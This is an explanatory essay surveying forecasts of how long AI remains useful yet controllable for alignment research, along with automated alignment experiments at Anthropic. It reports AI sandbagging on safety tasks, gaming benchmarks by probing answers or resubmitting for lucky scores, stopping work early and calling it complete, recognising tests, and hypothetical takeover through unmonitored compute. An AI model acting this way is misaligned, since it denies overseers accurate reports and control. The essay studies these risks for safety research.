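### Ten times the labour

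Greenblatt first described the starting point as AI making up 90% of a company's useful workforce, adjusted for quality. When a commenter questioned whether that was the same as employees running ten times faster, Greenblatt replied that he meant the tenfold speedup. Credible people inside the companies would judge whether AI had reached that point. The baseline for the speedup is having only the AI that was public in January 2023, and the speedup excludes indirect gains such as training data written by AI.

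Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of tenfold labour by January 2027 and 50% by January 2030. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, and Beth Barnes of METR held similar views. Greenblatt's median for AI able to do virtually all remote work was 1.5 years later. After two years, AI would be capable enough to make immediate takeover "very plausible" if nobody took countermeasures. A later comment in the same discussion, apparently also Greenblatt's, moved the dates for tenfold labour to October 2027 and January 2031.

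Those two years are close to a forecast of the useful period, but they probably start too late, since AI helps with research well before it makes labour ten times as productive. They could end too early, because good countermeasures would keep AI manageable beyond Greenblatt's milestone, or too late, because Carlsmith's sweet spot ends before takeover becomes very plausible.

People outside the companies might also miss some of that time. Greenblatt guessed that if AI came early, people in his circles would know what was going on within about six months. He thought such a delay could be fatal even for them, because AI might progress so quickly.

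### What AI is like at each speedup

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* sets out the levels behind this forecast. It assumes a company spends as much on running its AI as on salaries and has had about six months to get used to the AI.

| Level | How capable the AI seems | Length of task it can do | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x labour | Like a weak new junior engineer at Google, but very fast, persistent and knowledgeable | 4 hours | 1.6 times faster |
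| 10x labour | Like a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic, with the same advantages | 2 days | 3.2 times faster |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Like a top expert in virtually every field | More than a year | Perhaps 15 times faster |

The progress figures in the first two rows assume that software accounts for two-fifths of AI progress and that the rest continues at its old speed. Experiments also compete for computing power, which takes back some of the gain in software, perhaps a quarter of it at the 3x level:

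overall speed = 3/5 + 2/5 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 1.6

Research would go 1.8 times as fast if limited computing power didn't reduce the gain from AI, and 1.4 times as fast if it halved that gain. At the 10x level, the same assumptions give a range of 2.8 to 4.6.

At 3x, a safety researcher would probably have a fast assistant that does tasks of a few hours and often asks for help. At 10x, AI could do most of the engineering in a safety project while people choose what to investigate. Top-expert-dominating AI wouldn't need human help, so people would mainly have to decide whether to believe its results.

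An overall speed of 3.2 implies that software research runs about 6.5 times faster. If alignment research sped up as much, two years at the 10x level would be worth 13 years without AI. But beyond AI research, the breakdown's numbers apply only to digital research that is as measurable and that developers have optimised AI for as much. Alignment research probably meets neither condition, so 13 years is too high.

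The task lengths in the table were tentative guesses and now look too low, because AI can apparently handle two-day tasks long before it makes anyone ten times as productive. By April 2026, Greenblatt could get AI to complete pieces of safety research that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but he estimated that AI was making engineers only about 1.6 times faster.

### How the odds have moved

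Most of Greenblatt's later forecasts are for the full automation of AI research.

| Date of forecast | Chance of full automation by the start of 2029 | Longer-range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 25% | 50% by the start of 2033 |
| August 2025 | About 15% | 45% by the start of 2033 |
| April 2026 | About 26% | Median of early 2031 for a slightly easier milestone |
| Summer 2026 | Not given | Around 2030 or 2031 |

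The first row agrees with his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, in which he gave a 25% chance within four years and a 50% chance within eight. He was forecasting when the capability would exist, whether or not companies used it. AI then succeeded about half the time at isolated programming tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Recent progress suggested that it would reach tasks of eight or 16 hours in a little under two years. He thought that once AI could do week-long tasks, companies could get close to automating a research engineer's job with some extra work.

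Greenblatt also told 80,000 Hours that he expected the length of these tasks to double every two to four months over the following year. On 20 August 2025, after GPT-5's release, he published lower odds. The doubling time in 2025 had been about 135 days, or four and a half months. That was shorter than in 2024, but several much larger training runs had not produced a big jump.

From there, Greenblatt expected a doubling about every 170 days. At that rate, AI would need four more years to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. His median estimate for going from that point to fully automated research engineering was about two years, and automating the rest of AI research might take another three to 18 months. These steps would put full automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033, which roughly fits a 45% chance by the start of 2033. For it to happen before 2029, AI would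 probably have to manage the month-long tasks by the start of 2028. He gave that a 25% chance, since it required a doubling every 96 days.

Greenblatt raised his odds less than eight months after lowering them, in an essay for Redwood Research published by 6 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done significantly better than he expected, and then Opus 4.6 did so again. He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on easily checked programming tasks than on METR's tests, when it was about 20 times longer. He expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026, so he now thought progress that year would be faster than in 2025 instead of slower.

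Greenblatt's April median for "parity", a milestone he took from Cotra, is early 2031. He put the chance of parity by the end of 2028 at 30%. A company reaches parity when it would rather fire everyone who works on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. People may still be useful then. Full automation is a stricter milestone, at which firing everyone would slow the company by only about 5%.

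The essay also gives a median of about 1.75 years from parity to top-expert-dominating AI, assuming parity arrives before 2035. Greenblatt's medians for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, so subtracting one from the other would give a gap about twice as long. He would expect a shorter gap if parity came as early as mid-2028.

In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a summer 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt forecast that AI would beat people at any job by around 2033, and probably within a year of full automation. This is consistent with the 1.75 years, since parity comes before full automation. He expected four or five years' worth of AI progress in that year. Five years of progress is roughly the jump from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos 5.

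The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that training AI on small, checkable research problems would teach it to rethink a field. His example was the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data and computing power. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics, and that people can explain scaling laws very quickly. He thinks that AI mostly lacks good intuitions about experiments, and that it can already match mediocre machine learning researchers, who don't contribute much. Even if he is right about machine learning, alignment may depend more on deep new ideas, which would make Patel's doubt more serious there.

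All of these forecasts predate METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Under the formula above, that means labour is about 3.3 times as productive, with a range of 2.8 to 4.5 depending on how much a shortage of computing power slows research. Judging by the title of an essay listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt had written that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Mythos really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. METR's estimate is uncertain, but a median of 2031 now looks late by his own standard.

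### Why programming changes first

AI can do huge programming projects when it can check its own work. It writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because the tests expose it. Greenblatt thinks that once AI can notice and fix its mistakes reliably enough, longer tasks stop being much harder than shorter ones.

He tried this on two programming projects that would take people three to 30 years. After an hour or two of his guidance, the AI completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research problem, where others had already found the obvious improvements, the AI made only a few days to just over a week of progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was bad at choosing which ideas to try.

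Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside a company than on METR's tests. On easily checked programming that needs no new ideas, it is 20 times longer than on METR's tests. These figures imply that AI can handle tasks 40 to 60 times longer in that kind of programming than in a company's ordinary work.

Some AI research is easy to check, such as writing a faster version of a known design or building internal tools. But most needs either expensive experiments or good judgment about what to try and what the results mean. Greenblatt therefore expected even AI that was superb at programming to speed up AI research only moderately. He thinks judgment depends mostly on pretraining, which may be improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

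This could leave a fairly long stretch in which AI does most of the engineering but people still make the important decisions. That stretch may be the best part of the useful period for alignment work, because a scheming AI would have less influence over what people study and what they conclude. In August 2025 Greenblatt reasoned that it could also be longer if engineering is unexpectedly easy to automate, because AI would then have more left to learn before it could do the rest of research.

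### Safety research with the AI of early 2026

Greenblatt has tried to automate safety experiments, partly to find out what would stop companies from doing so later. At first, Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of the work. He got around this with better instructions and a program for managing several AIs. Poor judgment then became the main problem, since the AI made bad choices or considered results good when they weren't. He often made up for this by having it do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which meant a lot of low-value work.

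He still concluded that AI would soon often be able to automate many weeks of well-specified safety research. This excludes research where someone first has to work out what to ask, but the automation could give people more time for it.

In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt also says that current AI is misaligned in a mundane way that seriously reduces its productivity. On his programming projects, it failed to finish tasks or stopped working too soon, even when instructed to keep going. He suspects that some of what looks like stupidity in research projects is misalignment, or the result of training that rewarded the wrong things.

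His evidence comes from his own projects, and a model that stops early may have lost track of what he asked for. The cause may not matter much for alignment research at first, because if an AI calls unfinished work complete, people have to check everything either way, and checking is already the slow part. The cause matters more later, because a more capable AI would probably stop making such honest mistakes, while one that had learned to seek approval could get better at hiding what it left out.

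Greenblatt and Patel debated at length whether an AI that breaks rules to score well on a task would, as a superintelligence, join with others to take over the world. One of their examples was a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such rule-breaking shows that companies cannot yet make AI reliably do what they ask, even on work where mistakes are easy to find, but it does not establish that a superintelligence would attempt a takeover.

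### When companies automate themselves

Greenblatt expects AI companies to automate their own work before most other work. They understand it best, they pay their staff very high salaries, and their leaders think faster AI research is worth even more than the wages it saves. Their demand for AI could make it scarce for everyone else.

In the 80,000 Hours interview he guessed that OpenAI used about a quarter of its computing power for serving customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. A company that had automated its research might use a fifth for running its AI workers, three-fifths for experiments and a fifth for training, leaving almost nothing for customers. He thought people might even take back some automated jobs outside AI companies as the price of using AI rose, at least if AI came soon and computing power was scarce. Alignment researchers outside the leading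 companies would face the same prices, so they might lose access to the best AI when it could help them most.

He also thinks takeover becomes plausible "pretty quickly" after a company automates itself. AI would write so much of the code, and work so fast, that people might not know which programs had run. A misaligned AI could use some of the company's computers unmonitored and, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, sabotage alignment research and make its successor loyal to itself.

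An untrustworthy AI might not look aggressive. In the story Greenblatt finds most plausible, the AIs stay cooperative and produce cures and economic growth, while people believe they have solved alignment. He is unsure how much intelligence alone would help AI take over, since it may also need weapons, factories or robots. If it does need them, people could still be able to stop AI for some time after they can no longer tell whether its research is honest.

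In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 35%, and the chance of any catastrophic outcome, including such a takeover or people using AI to seize power, at about 50%. The 35% covers the whole course of AI development, so it isn't the chance that AI at the 10x level would be scheming. Shlegeris said that dangerous concentrations of power, or people making terrible choices about the future, might be as large an uncertainty for him as takeover, or larger.

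### What would justify handing over the research

Greenblatt thinks even a scheming AI could be a great help with safety research. He thinks the larger difficulty is the research itself. People need to reach a point where they can safely stop doing it, and he has said that Redwood's best ideas for getting there "aren't amazing". He described Redwood as more sceptical of automated safety research than the AI companies, but less sceptical than most people on the forum LessWrong.

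He would aim to stop once AI can replace almost all people, including top researchers, and people can trust it on questions they can't check themselves. The most important of these questions is how to proceed from there. The AI wouldn't have to be vastly superhuman, and people wouldn't have to trust it to decide the whole future. For example, it could take over aligning smarter AI.

He would start by ruling out scheming, because a schemer can behave well on any test it recognises. Researchers could then test whether the AI was wise and use the results to improve it, taking care not to train it merely to pass the tests.

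Ruling out scheming is the hard part. One idea is to deliberately build many AIs that scheme and study which methods detect and fix the scheming, but smarter AIs might realise they are in an experiment and interfere with it. Another idea is to build AI that can't do much thinking except in words people can read, so that it has too little capacity for hidden reasoning to scheme. Greenblatt expected companies to build more tightly integrated systems by default, and thought AI that thinks mostly in readable words might be quite hard to get working.

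Greenblatt expects top-expert-dominating AI, which is roughly AI that can replace top researchers, about 1.75 years after parity. In his early-2025 forecast, AI that makes takeover very plausible would arrive only about half a year after AI that can do virtually all remote work. People would therefore have to finish this research at about the time when mistakes become most dangerous, and the AI they want to trust may be one of the first that could take over.

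As an alternative, he considers countries agreeing that for a long time, such as ten years or more, they won't build AI they can't control. They could then use AI that is still manageable to help work out what to do next. This would lengthen the useful period by political means, but in all his dates for parity and what follows, he mostly leaves out aggressive efforts to slow AI.

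## How long do Open Philanthropy authors expect the period to last?

Ajeya Cotra expects about 12 months to pass between AI automating nearly all AI research and superintelligence that people can't control. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, who also formed their views while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), give no such estimate. Karnofsky assumed a length of time to see what a careful company could do with it, and Carlsmith asks what work has to fit into the time available.

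### Karnofsky's head start

In a 2022 exercise he called "nearcasting", Karnofsky asked what people should do if transformative AI, which could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrived in a world otherwise much like that of 2022. He imagined a company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build such AI within a year. In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Magma then has more than six months but less than two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

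Karnofsky assumed these numbers rather than forecasting them, and he thought the real transition would probably be somewhat slower than his set-up implied. The six months to two years are also Magma's lead over its rivals, so they don't measure the useful period. He noted that the whole scenario could take longer, because Magma keeps trying to stay ahead.

At first Magma works on alignment and computer security, and makes deals with other AI companies to reduce the pressure to race. Once it is confident that some of its transformative AI is safe, it uses that AI to help build safer successors and to reduce the danger from less careful developers. Karnofsky expects this to happen in rounds, rather than expecting a single moment when someone solves alignment. In each round, Magma makes a system as safe as it can, then uses it to improve the methods for the next. If each round took three months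 (an invented figure), Magma's lead would cover two to eight rounds.

Karnofsky thought alignment research might not have to keep up with capabilities research for long, because one alignment method that kept working as AI improved, or one convincing demonstration of danger, could be enough. If Magma's lead still proved too short, governments might have to suppress dangerous AI projects, by force if necessary. As a last resort, Magma might deploy AI that had a real chance of causing a catastrophe if a rival was about to deploy something worse.

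The assumed lead now looks generous. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects the top few companies to be within about a month of each other when AI starts to automate much of AI research. A company with a one-month lead could hold back for six months only if its rivals did too.

Karnofsky cofounded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023. He later left to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*.

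### Cotra's crunch time

Cotra led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety in 2024. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her on 20 October 2025, says she was a senior adviser there at the time and has since joined METR.

Her "crunch time" starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading AI company, and perhaps at all of them. Progress that would otherwise take 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. The AI might not be very dangerous at first, but it could very quickly become so.

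Cotra's default estimate is about 12 months from that point to superintelligence that could easily take over the world. This estimate is tentative, and elsewhere in the interview she mentions windows of six months, 18 months, two years and six years.

Crunch time covers only the later part of the useful period. Cotra says people shouldn't wait for it, and by October 2025 AI was already giving big speedups to safety researchers she knew. Crunch time also ends after the useful period does, because it runs until superintelligence. Her default therefore implies that the useful period lasts less than 12 months after AI research is almost fully automated. She doesn't estimate how long the part before that lasts.

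She gives no date for the start of crunch time either. She expects top-expert-dominating AI "probably in the early 2030s". The interview's written summary gives that date for the automation of AI research, but top-expert-dominating AI could do AI research and much else, so crunch time should have started by then, possibly well before. She thinks that within another year or two, AI might control enough robots to run the whole process of making more AI, from raw materials to chips.

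Cotra gives no percentages for any of this. The closest she comes is describing a panel from a year earlier. The moderator asked whether AI that can do everything humans can was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands and she didn't, which suggests she put the chance at 50% or less. She said all of this before her post about how much AI was already accelerating AI research.

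### Moving AI labour to protective work

During crunch time, Cotra wants companies to shift as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting people from later AI, though she doesn't specify a share. She sees a range of options from a full pause, where none of the world's AI labour goes into further AI progress, to the default, where almost all of it does.

She puts alignment first, because everything else depends on AI that is honest and does what people ask. She also wants AI to find and fix security holes in power grids and weapons systems before attackers find them. In biology, it could help detect new pathogens, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment. AI might also help people find the truth together and negotiate compromises, including between the United States and China.

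A misaligned AI would have reasons to do all of this work badly. If it wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon, for example, it wouldn't want them to have good defences. Cotra is still fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early AI they don't fully trust, by monitoring and restricting it.

She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies don't carry it out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to help make later AI safe, but none has said what share of its AI labour it will use for this. Under pressure from competitors, a company with AI equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety.

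That would be 0.1% of the workforce. Even if crunch time lasted ten years, those 100 would do only 1,000 person-years of safety work, assuming the workforce didn't grow. A company that put half of its AI labour into safety would get 50,000 person-years in one year. By this count, the share of labour that goes to safety matters more than the length of the period.

More AI workers can't fully make up for a lack of time, though. Cotra points out that a deep theoretical problem may require three or four insights, each building on the last. A hundred AIs can look for the next insight in parallel, but they can't start on the third before one of them has found the second. Building factories and negotiating treaties also takes time, however good the AI's advice is, so she wants people to start now on whatever takes longest to set up.

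Wiblin suggested that companies could agree to use half of their computing power for safety. Cotra expected such a contract to raise antitrust problems. A legal requirement would need regulators expert enough to decide what counts as safety research, and she didn't think they existed yet. She preferred that companies raise the share gradually as AI improves, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes.

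The plan also needs a window of at least six months to a year, even if nobody slows down much. If AI went from useful to superintelligent in days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice in time. A longer window could also be useless if the AI were very good at AI research but bad at everything else. In most cases, she thinks, people could use its research ability to build AI with the missing skills. But the narrow AI might happen to find a design for general superintelligence before it was any help with safety.

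### Noticing that it has started

Anyone who hopes to use a 12-month window needs to know when it opens, and a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best AI secret. Cotra wants companies to publish several kinds of evidence:

- their best internal benchmark scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, even if they haven't released a new model
- the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, which shows how far people have left the process
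- how many higher-level decisions they leave to AI
- results of any internal trials in which some teams get a new AI tool before others
- their most worrying safety incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the records

She doubts that benchmarks alone would convince anyone. When AI reaches the top score on one set, researchers make a harder one, and even a perfect score on the benchmarks of 2025 wouldn't have shown that AI could take over the world. The clearest sign would be a company discovering insights faster than before. But this sign comes late, because the acceleration has to begin before anyone can measure it. If it took three months to become obvious, people would have lost a quarter of a 12-month window.

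Cotra would rather companies published this information than sent it only to a government agency, which might have too few technical staff to interpret it quickly. She thinks a warning would need a society-wide debate, as happened with COVID, and would be more convincing if well-known sceptics looked at the data and changed their minds.

If the signs were clear, she would want the transition to take ten to twenty years instead of one. She would rather move forward slowly, with many small pauses, than stop for ten years and start again, because AI might improve in a sudden jump after the restart. It might even be worth making AI a little more capable first, if that made it much better at something like biological defence while people could still control it.

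### What has to fit into the time

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith gives no dates or length for the useful period. He argues that people should aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which is AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it could help solve the rest of the alignment problem. People might still supervise it, so reaching this milestone doesn't mean handing the research over to AI.

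Carlsmith expects that AI able to escape human control could also do expert-level alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. So someone would probably have AI that *could* serve as an alignment MVP for at least some time before losing control. In a comment on the essay, he allows that AI at some capability levels may be able to take over but not do such research. In that case the alignment MVP would arrive too late, though weaker AI might still have helped.

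Whether people can get this research out of the AI depends heavily on how they can check it. Carlsmith distinguishes *empirical* alignment research, in which researchers can test ideas with experiments, from *conceptual* alignment research. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to scheme and see whether their methods detect it. He thinks empirical work is about as easy to check as work in biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling correct results from incorrect ones.

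Conceptual work includes identifying new dangers, choosing an overall strategy and arguing that a system is safe enough to use. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy, and experts often disagree for a long time. The line between conceptual and empirical work can move. Researchers could once only argue about whether AI would deceive its trainers, but they can now test some of those arguments on more capable models. A deep theory also counts as empirical if it makes predictions that people can check in time, as Einstein's theory of relativity did.

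Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first. Large numbers of AIs could then run experiments on how to supervise AI, read its internal workings and predict its behaviour in new situations. Better methods for these would help people decide whether to trust AI on conceptual questions. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

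That optimism matters for the length of the period, because people could begin the plan before they knew how to check conceptual work. But Carlsmith accepts that even the case for trusting an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that many tasks in alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, so even AI that isn't scheming could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

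### How the effort could run out of time

Carlsmith describes several ways to fail.

| Problem | What happens |
|---|---|
| Scheming | AI sabotages the research or deliberately does less than it can |
| Poor evaluation | AI learns to flatter people or cheat on tests, or people can't tell whether its work is good |
| Too little data | The field is young, with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback |
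| Too little preparation | Nobody builds the tools and training that this kind of research needs |
| Too little time | People get an alignment MVP but can't use it for long enough |
| Too little investment | A company gives the work too little computing power, money or staff |
| The problem is too hard | No amount of research at the level of top experts is enough |

Companies can collect data and build tools before AI is ready to use them. If preparing the AI for alignment research takes nine months, a company that starts when a 12-month window opens has three months left for the research, while one that prepared earlier has all 12.

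Scheming could also take up time, because people would have to check results much more thoroughly. Carlsmith thinks the first AI capable of expert-level alignment research might not scheme, especially if it arrives soon and resembles the models of early 2025, which he thought very unlikely to be scheming. If it would scheme by default, researchers might be able to detect and prevent this. They could also use a scheming AI for work they can check very reliably, while blocking its opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith considers using a scheming AI very dangerous and would do it only long enough to learn how to rule out scheming in later AI.

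Commercial incentives may help with evaluation, because companies also need to check AI's work in medicine, business and capabilities research. Carlsmith worries that companies might solve this problem too late. If AI automated capabilities research well before the other sciences, much of the useful period could be over by the time companies had better ways to check AI's work.

This is one reason he wants restraint on capabilities even if automated alignment research works. Automation might make a shorter delay sufficient, but he thinks rushing through the work in the middle of an intelligence explosion would still be extremely dangerous. He puts so much weight on automation because he doubts that countries will manage a long global pause. He doesn't say how much delay would be enough.

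Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and constitution. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues, speaking only for himself, that people need enough time at *each* stage to make sure the next AI won't destroy humanity. If Cotra's 12 months contained, for illustration, four new generations of AI, people would have three months for each, compared with two and a half years if the four were spread over ten years.

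## Will AI speed up alignment research as early as capabilities research?

Most forecasts give one date for when AI research will be automated and don't separate alignment from capabilities. If AI speeds up capabilities research first, the period when AI is useful for alignment research but still manageable starts later than that date suggests. It doesn't end any later, because capabilities research determines when AI becomes able to defeat human control, so any lag in alignment research shortens the period. The lag may already have begun, since Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold of doubled capabilities progress.

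### A forecast for ten areas of research

A forecaster on the EA Forum expects AI to speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold, compared with current tools, before it does the same for most safety research. The forecaster gives no dates.

The forecaster picked five areas of alignment research and five of capabilities research, and rated them from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier for AI to speed up. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also gave ratings, which counted somewhat less than the forecaster's own. The table shows the weighted averages.

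| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act) | 7.35 |
| AI control (getting safe work from untrusted AI) | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internals) | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work people can't easily check) | 4.76 | Post-training | 6.21 |
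| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

The exception is pre-training, which scores below three of the safety areas because it needs so much computing power that extra AI labour helps less.

The forecaster spent about a week on this, warned that the model was highly uncertain and asked readers to take the conclusions lightly. The scores also can't be converted into time, so a gap of 1.24 points could mean a lag of a month or several years.

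The published ratings do make it possible to work out how much each factor contributes to the gap. Positive numbers favour capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | +1.18 |
| More engineering, less new insight | 1.5 | +0.38 |
| Less risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| More data to train on | 0.2 | +0.08 |
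| Shorter tasks | 1.0 | +0.01 |
| Less need for computing power | 2.5 | −1.05 |

The advantage in feedback is almost as large as the whole gap, because the other factors nearly cancel out. The advantage in engineering matters about a third as much. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap to 0.14, so this forecast also partly depends on whether experiments need too much compute, which is disputed. If chips are the main constraint, AI labour helps capabilities research less, and alignment research may not fall far behind.

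The low weight on scheming is also debatable. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught its GPT-6 Astra model deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. If sabotage mattered as much as feedback, the gap would roughly double.

### Will capabilities research keep its clearer feedback?

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) supports the argument about feedback. Capabilities researchers can use benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a programming test on which the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, probes of the model's internals found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this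 in only about 1%.

In a comment on the EA Forum forecast, one reader expected capabilities researchers to lose some of their advantage over safety researchers. Once AI can do week-long tasks, testing whether a change has improved it will take weeks, unless researchers have a faster substitute. Pre-training has one, which is how well the model predicts text, but most other areas don't. Safety researchers have always relied on substitutes, because the direct test would be to give an AI enough power to take over and see what it does.

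Alignment tests may get slower as well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) warns that some failures may only appear when AI works on its own for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. Even if both kinds of test take equally long, a capabilities researcher learns at the end whether the AI did the task, while an alignment researcher may see a week of good behaviour and still not know the reason for it. The gap in feedback between the two fields will therefore probably shrink but not disappear.

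### The case for equal gains

Much alignment research is ordinary machine learning, in which researchers change a model's training and measure how the model behaves. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that this empirical work needs nearly the same abilities as capabilities research, so AI that can do one should be able to do the other. He expects conceptual work to be harder to automate. He counts benchmark design as conceptual, although the same people now usually design the benchmarks and run the experiments.

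AI can't yet do all of capabilities research either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one published too recently for them to know about. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, but it suggests that AI has difficulty coming up with new ideas in both fields.

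Even if AI could be equally good at both kinds of research, it will speed up alignment research less if companies train it mostly for capabilities research. Several benchmarks measure how well AI does capabilities research, but frmsaul found only narrow ones for safety research and proposes building a comprehensive one.

### Two experiments at Anthropic

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem that Aschenbrenner had worked on at OpenAI, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

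score = (result − weak model's result) / (result with correct answers − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

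The result only partly carried over to other work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. One of the agents' top methods made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, though the researchers made only a limited attempt.

The agents also cheated in ways that nobody had predicted. Some worked out the correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. In the programming task, where they had to predict whether code was correct, they ran it instead.

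People chose the problem, built the datasets, gave each agent a rough starting direction and disqualified results obtained by cheating. Agents without a starting direction soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Building the test and catching the cheating were also meaningful work, although Clark, writing about the study in Import AI (2026), called proposing research directions the only meaningful role left to people.

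In the second experiment, in August, Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The score was again the share of a gap closed, this time the gap between the untreated model and perfect behaviour. The researchers took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

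For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method, together covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a researcher's idea to start from made no clear difference this time, compared with letting them choose their own.

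The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts. But each agent cost only about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. At that rate, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's pay for a day, not counting the cost of the chips for training.

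People still chose the failures, checked the benchmarks and wrote the rules. An automated monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a lucky score.

Chen and colleagues also had one model try to align a more capable one, which is closer to what the useful period requires. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive, but it doesn't mean that Sonnet 5 did nine-tenths of the work of aligning Opus 4.8, because Sonnet 5 was working to raise that same audit score and the early version had already had some alignment training.

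### What a good score says about work that is hard to check

These experiments show that AI can search for alignment methods quickly and cheaply once people give it a score worth improving, but not that it can judge whether a score measures what people care about. Someone still has to decide what good results on ten known failures imply about a more capable model, which might fail in a new way.

Another team saw this difference when it asked a group of Claude agents to gather evidence for an essay and had an AI judge the result. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, because the agents had found that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. In the team's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could no longer raise their score, they built harder tests of their own and solved those. So a clear score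 makes research easier to automate, but it can also lead AI away from what the researchers wanted.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that it is difficult to combine many results into one judgement about whether a model is safe. To use invented numbers, suppose that people start with a 50% suspicion that a new model is scheming, and then ten studies each give a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption and would have looked reassuring either way, the probability is about 9%. People who treated the studies as independent would then underestimate the probability of scheming by a factor of almost 100, even if every study was sound on its own terms.

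Capabilities researchers make such mistakes too, but they usually find out when the next model performs worse than they expected. In alignment, people might find out only after they have deployed a dangerous model. Training AI on human approval could make this worse, since the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

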